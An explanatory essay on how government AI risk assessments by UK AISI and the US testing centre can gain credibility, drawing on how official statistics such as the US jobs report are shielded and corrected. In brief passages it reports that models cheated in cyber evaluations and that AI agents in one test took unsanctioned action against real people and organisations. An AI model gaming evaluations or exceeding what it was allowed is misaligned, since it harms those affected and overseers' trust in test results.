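# What makes government AI risk assessments credible to a politically divided public

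## What government AI risk assessments are and what it means to find them credible

A government AI risk assessment is a public body's finding about what an AI system can do or how likely it is to cause serious harm. Governments began making these assessments in late 2023, partly to avoid relying on what AI companies say about their own systems. Officials use the findings when they write rules or plan defences. The findings also reach the public, which cannot repeat the tests and is divided along party lines, especially in the United States. An assessment is credible if its audience believes it, whether or not it is sound.

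### Who does the testing

Britain's government tests AI systems through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as "a research organisation within" the science and technology department. The institute has tested "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones, since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

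The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency whose older work is measurement. It opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

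Both bodies need the cooperation of the companies they examine. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements. When it signed new ones in May 2026, NIST (2026) explained that developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see the full extent of what the models can do. UK AISI also calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary.

Besides testing, CAISSI has a mandate to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. A reader inclined to doubt the centre could conclude from this that it has a stake in the results.

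### Measured capability and judgement of risk

These assessments contain two kinds of finding, measured capabilities and judgements of risk. Measured capabilities come from capability evaluations, in which testers give a system a task under stated conditions and record how far it gets. A judgement of risk starts from results like these and adds a forecast, for example that criminals will misuse the system, that it will fail where people depend on it, or that it will act against the wishes of the people running it (loss of control).

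In July 2026 the British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they placed the model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and directed it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. In one attempt out of ten, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody gave it a way in. They also noted that nobody was defending the simulated network, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the designers had deliberately built in a route to the goal.

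That conclusion goes only a little beyond the count, but the one that followed the next big result went further. In December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no planted route, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the quickest in 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article stressed that the model ran without its cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a set-up error gave it a head start, so the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

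In the standfirst of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, drew the wider conclusion that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That may be true, but drawing this conclusion from 12 runs on a simulated network requires assuming that attackers will obtain a model this strong, that its safeguards will not stop them, and that defenders will not adapt in time. The runs did not test any of these assumptions.

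The NCSC routinely produces forecasts of this sort. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which looks ahead to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and open sources. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, which means a probability of roughly 80 to 90% on the scale that British intelligence analysts share. An outsider with the right equipment could rerun a capability test, but nobody outside government can check the classified part of a forecast, and the predicted event may be years away. So two people who both accept "17 steps out of 32" can still disagree about the danger, and their politics can affect their view of the forecast more than their view of the count.

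### From test to published finding

Several people handle a finding before the public sees it, and a sceptic can suspect tampering at each stage without any evidence of it. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good example because *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method at length.

The testers first had to choose which tests to run. They used nine capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. On the three mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 roughly tied with the best American models, scoring 97.8% on one of them against 95.0% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. Someone could have made the Chinese model look level with its rivals, or far behind them, through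 the choice of benchmarks alone.

CAISI built the software benchmark PortBench and does not publish it. Keeping it private makes the test sounder, because developers may have trained their models on the questions in a public one, but it also means that doubters cannot inspect it. Z.ai had claimed that its model GLM-5.2 stood roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an "uncontaminated" benchmark.

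An assessment's results depend on its settings as well as its tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI has found that its evaluations give different measurements of capability when testers let a model use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. The American centre's scores also vary a little between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench in the centre's assessment of that model, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in its Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. A change in set-up could easily account for the gap, though a hostile reader might offer another explanation.

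An assessment's wording can also make readers doubt it. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release and also that it "lags behind the U.S. frontier". Both statements fit the data, but CAISI has to choose which one to put in the headline, and a centre with a mandate to promote American standards will attract suspicion if it leads with the American advantage. Journalists then make their own choice about what to emphasise. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, put the five hours in the headline and left the missing safeguards for the summary.

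The timing of an assessment is harder for outsiders to interpret. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 8 July 2026 but quotes a stock-market value from 17 July, so someone was still working on it at least nine days later. The discrepancy is probably innocent. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model for public download. Defenders needed the warning by then, but a Moonshot sympathiser could equally say that two governments had spoiled a rival's launch.

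Readers have the most trouble detecting what an assessor leaves out. Since the American centre was renamed in 2025, the models under assessment in its published list have been Chinese ones, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, with American models included for comparison. In 2024 its predecessor joined UK AISI in publishing tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. There are decent reasons for the change, since the centre's mandate covers "adversary" systems and testers can download an open-weight Chinese model without asking its maker. But the May 2026 agreements also allow for testing in classified settings, and a reader of the list cannot tell whether the results for American models were reassuring, alarming or never written up. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had stopped publishing its research, although it still issues guidance.

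### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for many years that the aim should be more trust in the trustworthy and less in everybody else, rather than more trust overall. Holly Rodgers, who reviewed research on trust for Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, quotes her remark in a 2013 talk that "the aim to have more trust is a stupid aim". On this account, trustworthiness means showing that one deserves trust, which others may or may not then give. Credibility is therefore more than a public relations problem of getting more people to trust the assessors.

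Being trustworthy and being trusted do not always go together in practice. On 4 August 2026 (the date given in MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts*, 2026), UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and said it was changing its procedures. An institute that cared only about being trusted would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. Publishing the incident was trustworthy conduct, but it may well have reduced trust in the institute.

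People may also trust an institution (its integrity, openness and impartiality) or its products (their accuracy and timeliness), a distinction drawn in the review for the Office for Statistics Regulation. The review also describes a 2024 British survey experiment in which people chose between hypothetical arrangements for sharing data. Their choices depended more on which organisations were involved than on the purpose of the sharing or the rules governing it. This result does not carry over directly to AI testing, but it suggests that good rules may not be enough to win people over.

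### Believing a claim one cannot check

Most people will never read a benchmark table, so they have to decide whether to believe the person describing it. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), a book about how voters manage with little information, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that a listener must think the speaker knows something the listener does not. The listener must also think that the two of them share an interest in the outcome or, failing that, that some outside force keeps the speaker honest, such as a real chance that somebody will check the claim or a penalty for lying.

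They tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants earned money by predicting coin tosses they could not see, on the advice of a speaker who was sometimes paid when they were wrong. Participants tended to follow the advice when the speaker gained from their success, or when a speaker with opposed interests faced a fine or the threat of verification. Otherwise they tended to ignore it.

In this account, persuasion depends on the listener's perceptions. A speaker who only seems knowledgeable and well disposed can still persuade a listener, which is how deception works. The conditions therefore explain why people trust a speaker, but they don't guarantee that the speaker is trustworthy.

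A government body's perceived interest in the outcome of an assessment can by itself divide an audience. Suppose two people each put the chance that a certain AI system is dangerous at 30%, and the body then announces that it is. The first person thinks the body would make that announcement 90% of the time if the system were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, this person's estimate rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. The second person agrees about the 90% but suspects that the body wants an excuse to regulate and would make the announcement 70% of the time even if the system were harmless. That person's estimate rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36%. If party loyalty determines who holds which suspicion, the announcement creates a partisan gap, a difference in belief between supporters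 of the two main parties.

### Why official statistics are the closest precedent

Governments have long faced this difficulty with statistics on unemployment, inflation and crime. The agencies that publish the figures are part of the government, the figures can embarrass it, and hardly anyone who hears them could repeat the surveys behind them. The Associated Press compared AI testing with American regulators' crash tests of cars. The comparison works well for the testing itself, but a bad crash test embarrasses a carmaker and seldom a president. A finding that AI systems are dangerous can embarrass an administration that has staked its economic policy on AI, much as a bad jobs report can, and a finding that they are harmless can embarrass one that has campaigned for strict rules.

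Britain's former Statistics Commission wrote, in a passage that Rodgers quotes, that users need to be confident that figures "have not been amended (or concealed or delayed)" to suit a policy or an argument. This standard covers wording, omission and timing. It covers the choice of test less well, and for AI that may be the most contestable stage, because testers must keep building new tests as models beat the old ones, whereas statisticians can repeat an established survey every month.

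### Acceptance across party lines

Acceptance across party lines means that supporters of both parties believe a finding to a similar degree, even if few of them believe it. An assessment accepted by 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans fails this test, although it has 60% support among equal numbers of each. An assessment accepted by 30% of each party passes but is of little use. A practice could also close the gap by making the more trusting party more suspicious, so the level of belief needs tracking along with the gap. People who accept the same finding can still want opposite laws.

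There are four main views on how to make these assessments credible. Some people would protect assessors from politicians by law, so that nobody in office can distort a finding to suit a party's interest. Advocates of openness would publish methods, uncertainties and corrections, so that assessors stay honest, whatever their interests, because others can check their work. Others want backing from both parties and from several assessors, so that each side hears the finding from someone it already trusts. Defenders of executive control would keep findings inside the government and the assessors close to the President, because they value candid and sometimes secret advice to the people who must act on it more than public belief.

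## The case for shielding assessors from politicians

Supporters of shielding argue that people discount a finding when they think someone who gains from it influenced it, so the government should make sure that nobody who gains could have done so. In the earlier example, the doubter's estimate of the danger rose only from 30% to 36%, because that person thought a harmless system would still be announced as dangerous 70% of the time. If the doubter learns that no politician can influence the announcement and lowers that 70% to 30%, the same announcement raises the estimate to about 56%. If the doubter lowers the 70% to 10% instead, the estimate rises to 79%, the same as the more trusting person's.

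People don't have to admire assessors to support shielding them from politicians. Shielding also suits a country where power changes hands. A rule that stops a Republican president from burying a figure will also stop a Democratic one, and each party will at times be in opposition, when it most needs that protection. American economic statistics are the most developed example of this shielding. They include the monthly jobs report, which presidents have good reason to want to influence.

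### A jobs report from survey to headline

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency inside the Labor Department, publishes the jobs report, normally at 8:30 on a Friday morning. It follows a release protocol, a set of fixed rules on when a finding comes out, who sees it first and who may comment. Most of these rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, which also coordinates federal statistics. OMB set them out in its *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation of Principal Federal Economic Indicators* (1985), known as Directive No. 3.

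The protection begins with release dates, which are set long before the survey. The last report of each year must list the date and time of every report in the following year, and the agency may depart from the list only in special, unforeseen circumstances, which it must explain. Without a calendar, an administration could rush out good news and delay bad news. Michael Horrigan, president of the Upjohn Institute, an employment research body, recounts in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?* (2026) that President Eisenhower announced favourable unemployment figures ahead of the November elections of 1954, 1956 and 1958, before published release dates became standard practice.

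The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 employers, covering some 631,000 worksites, how many people they have on the payroll. Federal law allows the answers to be used only for statistics. An official who knowingly discloses an identifiable answer commits a felony and risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025). Employers therefore have less reason to fear that another agency will use their answers against them, which gives readers less reason to suspect them of distorting the answers.

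Directive No. 3 also stops BLS from switching methods in response to unwelcome numbers. For a monthly series, BLS must announce a planned change at least three reports in advance and describe the change's effect in the first report that uses the new method. The rule binds career staff as well as politicians, which matters to readers who distrust the staff.

Anybody who has seen the tables and text could trade on them or leak them, so the agency has to secure all copies until the release time. It also has to publish quickly, if possible within 22 working days of the end of the period the figures describe, to leave less time for a leak.

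Another safeguard is to limit pre-release access, the right of ministers or officials to see a finding before the public does. BLS sends its figures to the President, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, as soon as they are ready. The President typically gets the jobs report a day early, according to The Spokesman-Review. Others may see the figures under embargo no more than 30 minutes before release, on conditions set by the head of the agency. Keeping the list of recipients short makes insider trading less likely and leaks easier to trace, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that the President's staff use the evening before release to prepare their own account of the number.

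At 8:30 BLS issues the report itself. Directive No. 4, from 2008, covers statistical releases more widely and requires statistical agencies to describe their figures in policy-neutral terms. A 2024 regulation goes further and, with a few narrow exceptions, bars the parent department from editing statistical releases. The Labor Secretary therefore cannot lawfully soften the headline. While Directive No. 4 was in draft, the watchdog group OMB Watch criticized it in *OIRA Issues New Standards for Disseminating Statistical Information* for not specifying who could receive figures in advance, whereas the 1985 text had made clear that early access was mainly for the President and policy officials.

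Under the 1985 text, executive branch employees may not comment publicly on a figure until at least one hour after its publication, except for agency staff whom the agency head has chosen to give technical explanations. The public and the markets therefore see the figure before they hear the administration's opinion of it.

Axios reported in *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) that newly arrived officials in several administrations were puzzled by this rule, and that some thought it outdated now that news travels so fast. Statisticians and economists have defended it. The American Economic Association argued in its *Comment in Response to 84 FR 14682 on Statistical Policy Directive* (2019) that the delay helps markets tell official figures from political comment. COPAFS, a council of professional associations concerned with federal statistics, argued in its *Comments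 on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19* that faster media make the rule more important, because officials can now reach the public without going through reporters.

In August 2023 the Office of Management and Budget (2023) proposed cutting the hour to thirty minutes, citing changes in communication technology. The American Economic Association replied that the proposal had barely discussed the trade-offs. The National Academies date the latest amendment of Directive No. 3 to 2024, which suggests that the budget office went ahead. The argument was mostly about traders and reporters, and the half hour probably makes little difference to a voter who hears the number on the evening news.

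### Nixon and the BLS

Several of these rules grew out of fights between presidents and statisticians, the best known in 1971. BLS career staff used to brief reporters each month on what the unemployment figures meant. Horrigan writes that President Nixon ordered an end to the briefings after the staff's interpretation differed from the administration's two months in a row. Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat, responded by calling the BLS commissioner before Congress's Joint Economic Committee to explain the figures in public.

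The dispute grew worse that summer. Nixon believed that a hostile group inside the bureau was slanting its account of the numbers, and he had an aide, Fred Malek, count the Jewish officials there. The department then moved Harold Goldstein, the career official who had given the briefings, to another job.

The waiting period also dates from Nixon's presidency, according to Axios. In 1971 Nixon silenced the statisticians while his own officials went on talking. Directive No. 3 does the reverse for the first hour, when the statisticians may explain the figure and officials have to keep quiet. The case for shielding cannot rest on accuracy alone, because Nixon could affect what the public heard about the numbers without changing any of them.

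### Which American rules still stand

Whether these rules survive depends partly on their legal form. Directive No. 1, from 2014, gave statistical agencies four duties: to publish relevant and timely figures, to be credible and accurate, to be objective, and to protect the confidentiality of the people who supply the data. Congress wrote these duties into the Evidence Act of 2018 and ordered other agencies to help the statisticians carry them out. The Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), usually called the Trust Regulation, turned them into detailed rules for 16 recognised agencies, including BLS and the Census Bureau. It took effect on 10 December 2024 and borrows heavily from Directive No. 1.

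Repealing the duties would take an act of Congress. Rewriting the Trust Regulation would normally take a published proposal and a comment period. A directive is easier to change because the budget office only has to issue a notice, and it can also grant agencies exceptions from Directive No. 3. An internal departmental policy is the weakest, as the Commerce Department showed on 19 August 2026.

On that date Commerce revised its scientific integrity policy without an announcement. The previous version, from January 2025, had promised that scientific findings would not be "suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* found that the revision removed both this language and the ban on political interference. One day earlier the Census Bureau, which is part of Commerce, had issued an unsigned report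 about voting by non-citizens. Robert Santos, who led the bureau under President Biden, told NPR that the report "exemplifies inappropriate influence". The department and the bureau did not respond to NPR's requests for comment.

The economist Justin Wolfers compared the two versions in his newsletter, Platypus Economics. The old policy required a full-time career official to protect scientific integrity and an annual public report on complaints. The new one lets any senior department employee hold the post and makes the reports confidential. Wolfers is a fierce critic of the change, but he credits the new policy with firmer action against scientists who fabricate data or plagiarise. He objects that it deals with rogue scientists but ignores rogue politicians.

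The Trust Regulation was still in force when Wolfers wrote in September 2026, and it still covers the Census Bureau. It requires figures to be free of undue influence and of "the appearance of undue influence", a phrase aimed at credibility. The Labor Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, judged BLS against Directive No. 3 in June 2026, so that directive also remains in use. Wolfers doubts that the regulation will help much if those in charge do not want to enforce it, particularly now that the public can no longer read Commerce's annual report. NIST, the home of the American AI testing centre, is not one of the 16 recognised agencies, so the pared-down Commerce policy applies to it and the Trust Regulation does not.

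American rules also leave the heads of some statistical agencies exposed to political pressure. The President appoints the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, and President Trump fired the commissioner in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

### The British design

Britain has gone further in separating its statisticians from ministers. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which began work in April 2008. It operates at arm's length from government and answers directly to Parliament. It oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces most of the main economic and population figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which sets standards and polices how public figures use statistics. In the United States, the chief statistician works inside the President's budget office.

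The UK Statistics Authority cannot fine ministers, so it relies mainly on public letters, which it has used to criticise both main parties. In December 2008 its first chair, Sir Michael Scholar, criticised Gordon Brown's Labour government for releasing selected knife-crime figures early, over the objections of statisticians. In September 2017 a later chair, Sir David Norgrove, wrote to the Conservative Foreign Secretary, Boris Johnson, about the claim that leaving the European Union would free £350 million a week. He called it "a clear misuse of official statistics". Correcting both parties gives supporters of each a reason to think that the Authority is not working for the other. These letters do not always change behaviour, and Johnson disputed Norgrove's.

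Under the 2007 Act, ministers kept control of the rules on pre-release access, which allowed ministers and officials to see figures up to 24 hours early. In 2017 the National Statistician, John Pullinger, ended the practice for ONS figures from 1 July because he judged that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. The Chancellor now learns the ONS's inflation rate when everybody else does, although other departments still give ministers early sight of their own statistics. In an earlier survey, reported in Research Live's *British public trust ONS statistics, ‘but not how they are used’*, 71% wanted official statistics released to everybody at the same time.

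Ending early access means ministers have to answer questions about a figure they have only just seen. The American directive tries to address this problem by allowing only as much early access as an orderly review of the data requires. Advocates of the British approach can reply that ministers should take an hour to read the figure before they talk about it.

### What the British trust figures measure

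Public trust in the British system is high. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent research institute, interviewed 2,364 adults for the Authority in late 2023. Of those who expressed a view, 87% trusted the ONS and 85% trusted its statistics. Trust in the ONS was about the same as in 2018 (88%) and 2021 (89%), although trust in other state institutions had fallen since 2021. And 72% agreed that ONS figures were free from political interference.

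The reasons people gave for trusting or distrusting ONS statistics are close to the argument for shielding. Among those who trusted the statistics, 63% said the ONS had no vested interest in the results or did not manipulate them, and 56% cited its expertise. Among those who distrusted them, the most common reason was that politicians misrepresent the figures (49%). Respondents also distinguished the statisticians from the politicians, since 68% disagreed that the government presents official figures honestly. However, people asked to explain their trust may simply choose the most respectable reason on offer.

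The percentages leave out everyone who answered "don't know". This is defensible, because a person who has never heard of the ONS can hardly have a settled view of it, and only 74% of respondents knew of it. But it makes trust look more widespread than it is. For illustration, if a quarter of the sample had no opinion, the 87% who trust the ONS would be 65% of all adults. If 40% had no opinion about political interference, the 72% would fall to 43%. NatCen's own summary page gives the 87% and 72% as shares of "respondents" and doesn't mention the exclusion.

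Removing "don't know" answers is a worse problem when the public is divided, because it can hide a gap between parties. If 60% of one party's supporters trust an agency, 10% distrust it and 30% don't know, while 30% of the other party's supporters trust it, 5% distrust it and 65% don't know, removing the "don't know" answers gives 86% trust in both parties. Yet supporters of the first party are twice as likely to trust the agency. The Authority's summary reports trust among frequent users of ONS statistics (99%) and non-users (82%), but does not split the results by party. People who agree to a long interview about official statistics may also be more trusting than those who refuse. Sir Robert Chote, then the Authority's chair, was careful to describe the results as trust "among those who respond".

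The survey cannot isolate the effect of ending early access either. Trust in ONS statistics rose from 81% in the earlier survey to 85% in 2023, but NatCen changed its survey method in between, and much else changed in the country. Chote also warned in 2024 that the next results might be different because the statistical system had recently faced difficulties, which then grew. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Strengthening confidence and support* (2025), an official review in June 2025 called for a consistent effort to improve the ONS's core statistics and for changes in its leadership. The National Statistician had stepped down in May, and Chote announced his own departure in July. The 2023 interviews came before all this, and shielding statisticians from ministers does not address the problems the review identified, which were the quality of the figures and the running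 of the office.

### When the protocol fails

The American protocol failed three times in 2024, and none of the failures involved a politician. In February a BLS employee emailed about 50 outside data users an inaccurate explanation of an unusual movement in the Consumer Price Index, the main measure of inflation. In May BLS put inflation data on its website 31 minutes early. In August a technical fault delayed a preliminary estimate of the correction to its job count, and staff gave the numbers to people who phoned or wrote in before BLS had posted them online.

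According to the Labor Department inspector general's *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026), the May failure began when a contractor started moving files at 7:58 instead of 8:00. A safeguard blocked automatic copying from 8:00 to 8:33, so it was not yet active. A firewall should have caught the mistake, but BLS had recently installed software that looked for another route when the usual one was closed, and nobody at BLS knew it could do this. The data went public at 7:59, and 72 internet service providers accessed them before 8:30.

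An outside team appointed by the Acting Labor Secretary had already reviewed all three cases. In *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision*, Swirsky, Arora and colleagues (2024) attributed them to human error and found that none involved the accuracy of the bureau's core data. BLS's own inquiry had found no dishonest motive. The outside team also noted that the bureau had gone more than ten years without a reportable release incident.

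BLS tightened its software controls, retrained staff and restricted release work to federal employees. It also introduced an "all-clear" message that staff must receive before they discuss a new release. In an audit dated 26 June 2026, the inspector general judged that the risk had fallen but that BLS still needed better testing procedures and a finished plan for communicating in a crisis. The inspector general also noted that BLS leaders had learned of the incidents up to an hour late, sometimes from social media.

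These breaches damaged equal access, although the numbers were sound. Horrigan calls such episodes "self-inflicted wounds" that can suggest political influence or favoured treatment, but he thinks they have been too rare for anyone to measure the harm. The breaches also show one benefit of a fixed protocol. Because the release time was public, anyone could see that 7:59 was too early. When an agency publishes whenever it likes, outsiders can't tell an early release from a normal one.

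President Trump was responsible for the breach of January 2026. At 8:20 p.m. on Thursday 8 January, about twelve hours before the December jobs report was due, he posted a chart of job changes since January 2025. It showed 654,000 more private-sector jobs and 181,000 fewer government jobs. CBS News reported that these totals matched the report BLS published the next morning. The chart was cumulative, so it did not show December's figure separately, but a trader could have subtracted the totals already published up to November and found December's change mixed with some revisions to earlier months.

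"When people give me things, I post them," Trump told reporters. The White House called the disclosure inadvertent and said it was reviewing its protocols. BLS's mistakes had led to internal inquiries, an outside review and an audit, but this time the office that broke the rule was reviewing itself. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, told Newsday that the law allows fines and even jail for early disclosure but that offenders have typically received only light punishment. The British rule would have prevented this breach because Trump would not have seen the figures before their release.

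### Rules that few people have heard of

The main objection to shielding is that most citizens do not know it exists. In Lupia and McCubbins's account of persuasion, a penalty or check on a speaker persuades only listeners who know about it. In the NatCen survey, only 22% of respondents knew of the UK Statistics Authority and 18% of its regulatory arm, yet 94% thought it important to have a body that keeps political interference out of official statistics. Many people in Britain therefore support a protection without knowing they already have it. Americans are probably no better informed about Directive No. 3.

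Defenders reply that citizens do not need to know the rules as long as the people they listen to know them. Journalists, traders and opposition politicians watch the protocol closely. The early inflation release of 2024 brought complaints, critical press coverage and questions from Congress. In January 2026 reporters matched the President's chart to the official report within a day. On this view the rules work mostly by preventing scandals, such as a jobs report held back until after an election, that would reach even voters who have never heard of the release calendar.

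Each of these groups is a less reliable messenger than the reply assumes. Journalists have limited attention, and a commentator in The American Prospect complained that "barely anyone noticed" the January disclosure. Many people also distrust them, at least in Britain, where 75% of NatCen's respondents disagreed that the media present official figures honestly. Opposition politicians notice breaches, but a complaint from one party acts as a partisan cue, which gives the President's supporters a reason to ignore it. During his first term, Trump several times broke the waiting period by posting about jobs numbers immediately after their release, and the criticism came from Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump revealed jobs data ahead of time on social media, breaking protocol*.

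Traders are the most convincing of the three, because they lose money if they believe a false figure, whichever party they vote for. If they keep trading on the jobs report, that is some evidence that it is honestly produced. But few voters watch how the bond market reacts to the report, so this evidence too has to reach them through journalists.

People who think career officials favour the other party will not be reassured that no politician can overrule those officials, and may well prefer an elected president to have the last word. Some of the rules address this worry, since the staff cannot pick the release date or change a method without notice. But they still decide how to treat missing answers and how to describe the result, and the only way to show a suspicious reader that they did this fairly is to let outsiders look at the work.

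## The case for open methods, stated uncertainty and public corrections

The case for openness starts with people who suspect the career staff themselves, because legal protection does little to reassure them. They do not have to trust the staff if someone who shares their suspicions can check the work and finds nothing wrong with it. Lupia and McCubbins found something similar in the laboratory, where participants followed the advice of a speaker with opposed interests when the speaker's claims might be verified.

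Independent checking could sway even the doubter from the earlier example, who distrusted the body so much that its announcement raised their estimated chance of danger only from 30% to 36%. Suppose the body publishes its tests and data, and experts whom the doubter trusts examine them. If the finding is false, the experts have an 80% chance of spotting the flaw and denouncing the finding. If it is true, they have a 10% chance of wrongly denouncing it. When they raise no objection, the doubter's estimate rises to 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.098), or about 71%, although the doubter trusts the body no more than before. The more trusting person's estimate rises from 79% to about 95%, so the gap between the two shrinks by nearly half.

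The calculation assumes that critics stay quiet when they find nothing wrong. If they would denounce the finding whether or not it was true, their verdict carries no information and the doubter's estimate stays at 36%. Openness means the doubter has to trust the assessor's critics instead of the assessor.

### What an open agency publishes

BLS publishes a handbook of its methods. Part of each jobs figure comes from a statistical model instead of employers' answers, and every month BLS publishes the size of that part for each sector. Once a year it shows how far off the model was. The law keeps individual employers' answers confidential, so outsiders cannot recheck them, but they can compare the totals with other records and with earlier versions of the same figure. The San Francisco Fed's *Revisions to Payroll Employment Gains in Historical Context*, a public web page, uses archived copies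 of past releases to measure monthly revisions back to 1990.

Error margins show how far a figure could be from the truth. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated that unemployment fell by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, with a margin of 96,000 either way, so the real fall could have been anywhere from 23,000 to 215,000. Agencies do not always give a margin, even for their best-known figures. The ONS publishes none for gross domestic product (GDP), the size of the economy, and says that no other G7 statistical office does either.

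A revision is a planned change to a published figure as fuller data arrive, while an error notice admits a mistake or an unplanned disruption. One release can include both. When BLS issued its yearly revision in February 2026, it added that it had had to reconstruct some of its banking data. The reconstruction accounted for about 1,000 of the 862,000 jobs in the revision, but anyone comparing the totals would have found the difference.

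Of these practices, outside review has suffered most lately. The Committee on National Statistics, an independent body, still studies the agencies' work, but Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* notes that the agencies have lost their advisory boards. Reason's *You Can Still Trust the BLS—for Now* blames the Trump White House for disbanding groups of unpaid outside economists and statisticians who advised BLS on improving its data.

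### Why the jobs figure changes

The payroll estimate, the monthly report's count of jobs, shows that an honest figure can change a lot after publication. BLS gives employers three months to report and publishes an estimate in each of those months. According to BLS slides, an average of 68% of the expected reports were in by the first estimate in 2020–2023, 89% by the second and 93% by the third. The Cleveland Fed's *BLS Benchmark Revisions* (2026) puts the recent share for the first estimate at just above 55%.

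BLS estimates job growth from employers that have reported for both the current month and the previous one. Suppose an industry had 1,000,000 jobs in April. Employers that meet the deadline for May reports had 200,000 of those jobs in April and have 200,400 now, a gain of 0.2%. BLS applies that rate to the whole industry, adds 500 jobs for the net effect of new firms and closures, and publishes a gain of 2,500. Then reports arrive from employers that had 100,000 jobs in April and have cut 100 since. The reporting employers now have 300,300 jobs in total, up 0.1% from 300,000, so BLS revises the industry's gain to 1,500. The revision doesn't mean anyone made a mistake. The first estimate assumed that late employers were growing as fast as prompt ones, but in this case they were shrinking.

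BLS also removes regular seasonal swings, such as those caused by school holidays, and recalculates that adjustment each month. In one breakdown for users, BLS attributed half of a combined upward revision of 56,000 jobs to late reports and half to the new seasonal adjustment.

The headline monthly job gain is a small difference between two very large numbers. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so an error of less than 0.1% in the total can wipe out a month's gain. That nearly happened in the report of 1 August 2025, when BLS cut its estimate of the May gain from 144,000 to 19,000 and the June gain from 147,000 to 14,000, as Horrigan recounts in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* traces nearly half of the change to government employers, largely in state and local education, which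 often report late.

Those cuts, 258,000 jobs in all, were unusually large. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, compared the first and third estimates of private-sector employment. The average gap, ignoring direction, rose from 0.028% of jobs (about 38,000) in 2015–2019 to 0.065% (about 88,000) in 2020–2025. Over the long run, upward and downward revisions nearly cancel out. In a BLS table of every monthly revision since 1979, the third estimate is on average 11,000 jobs higher than the first.

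BLS makes a bigger correction once a year, when it resets its March jobs figure to a near-complete count from the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers file with their state. It publishes a preliminary estimate of the change in late summer and the final one the following February. Over the ten years before 2025, these benchmark revisions averaged 0.2% of jobs in size, whether up or down. BLS cut its March 2025 figure by 862,000 jobs, or 0.5%, the largest cut since 2009 (*CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). Its preliminary estimate for March 2026 was a cut of only 79,000 (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2026).

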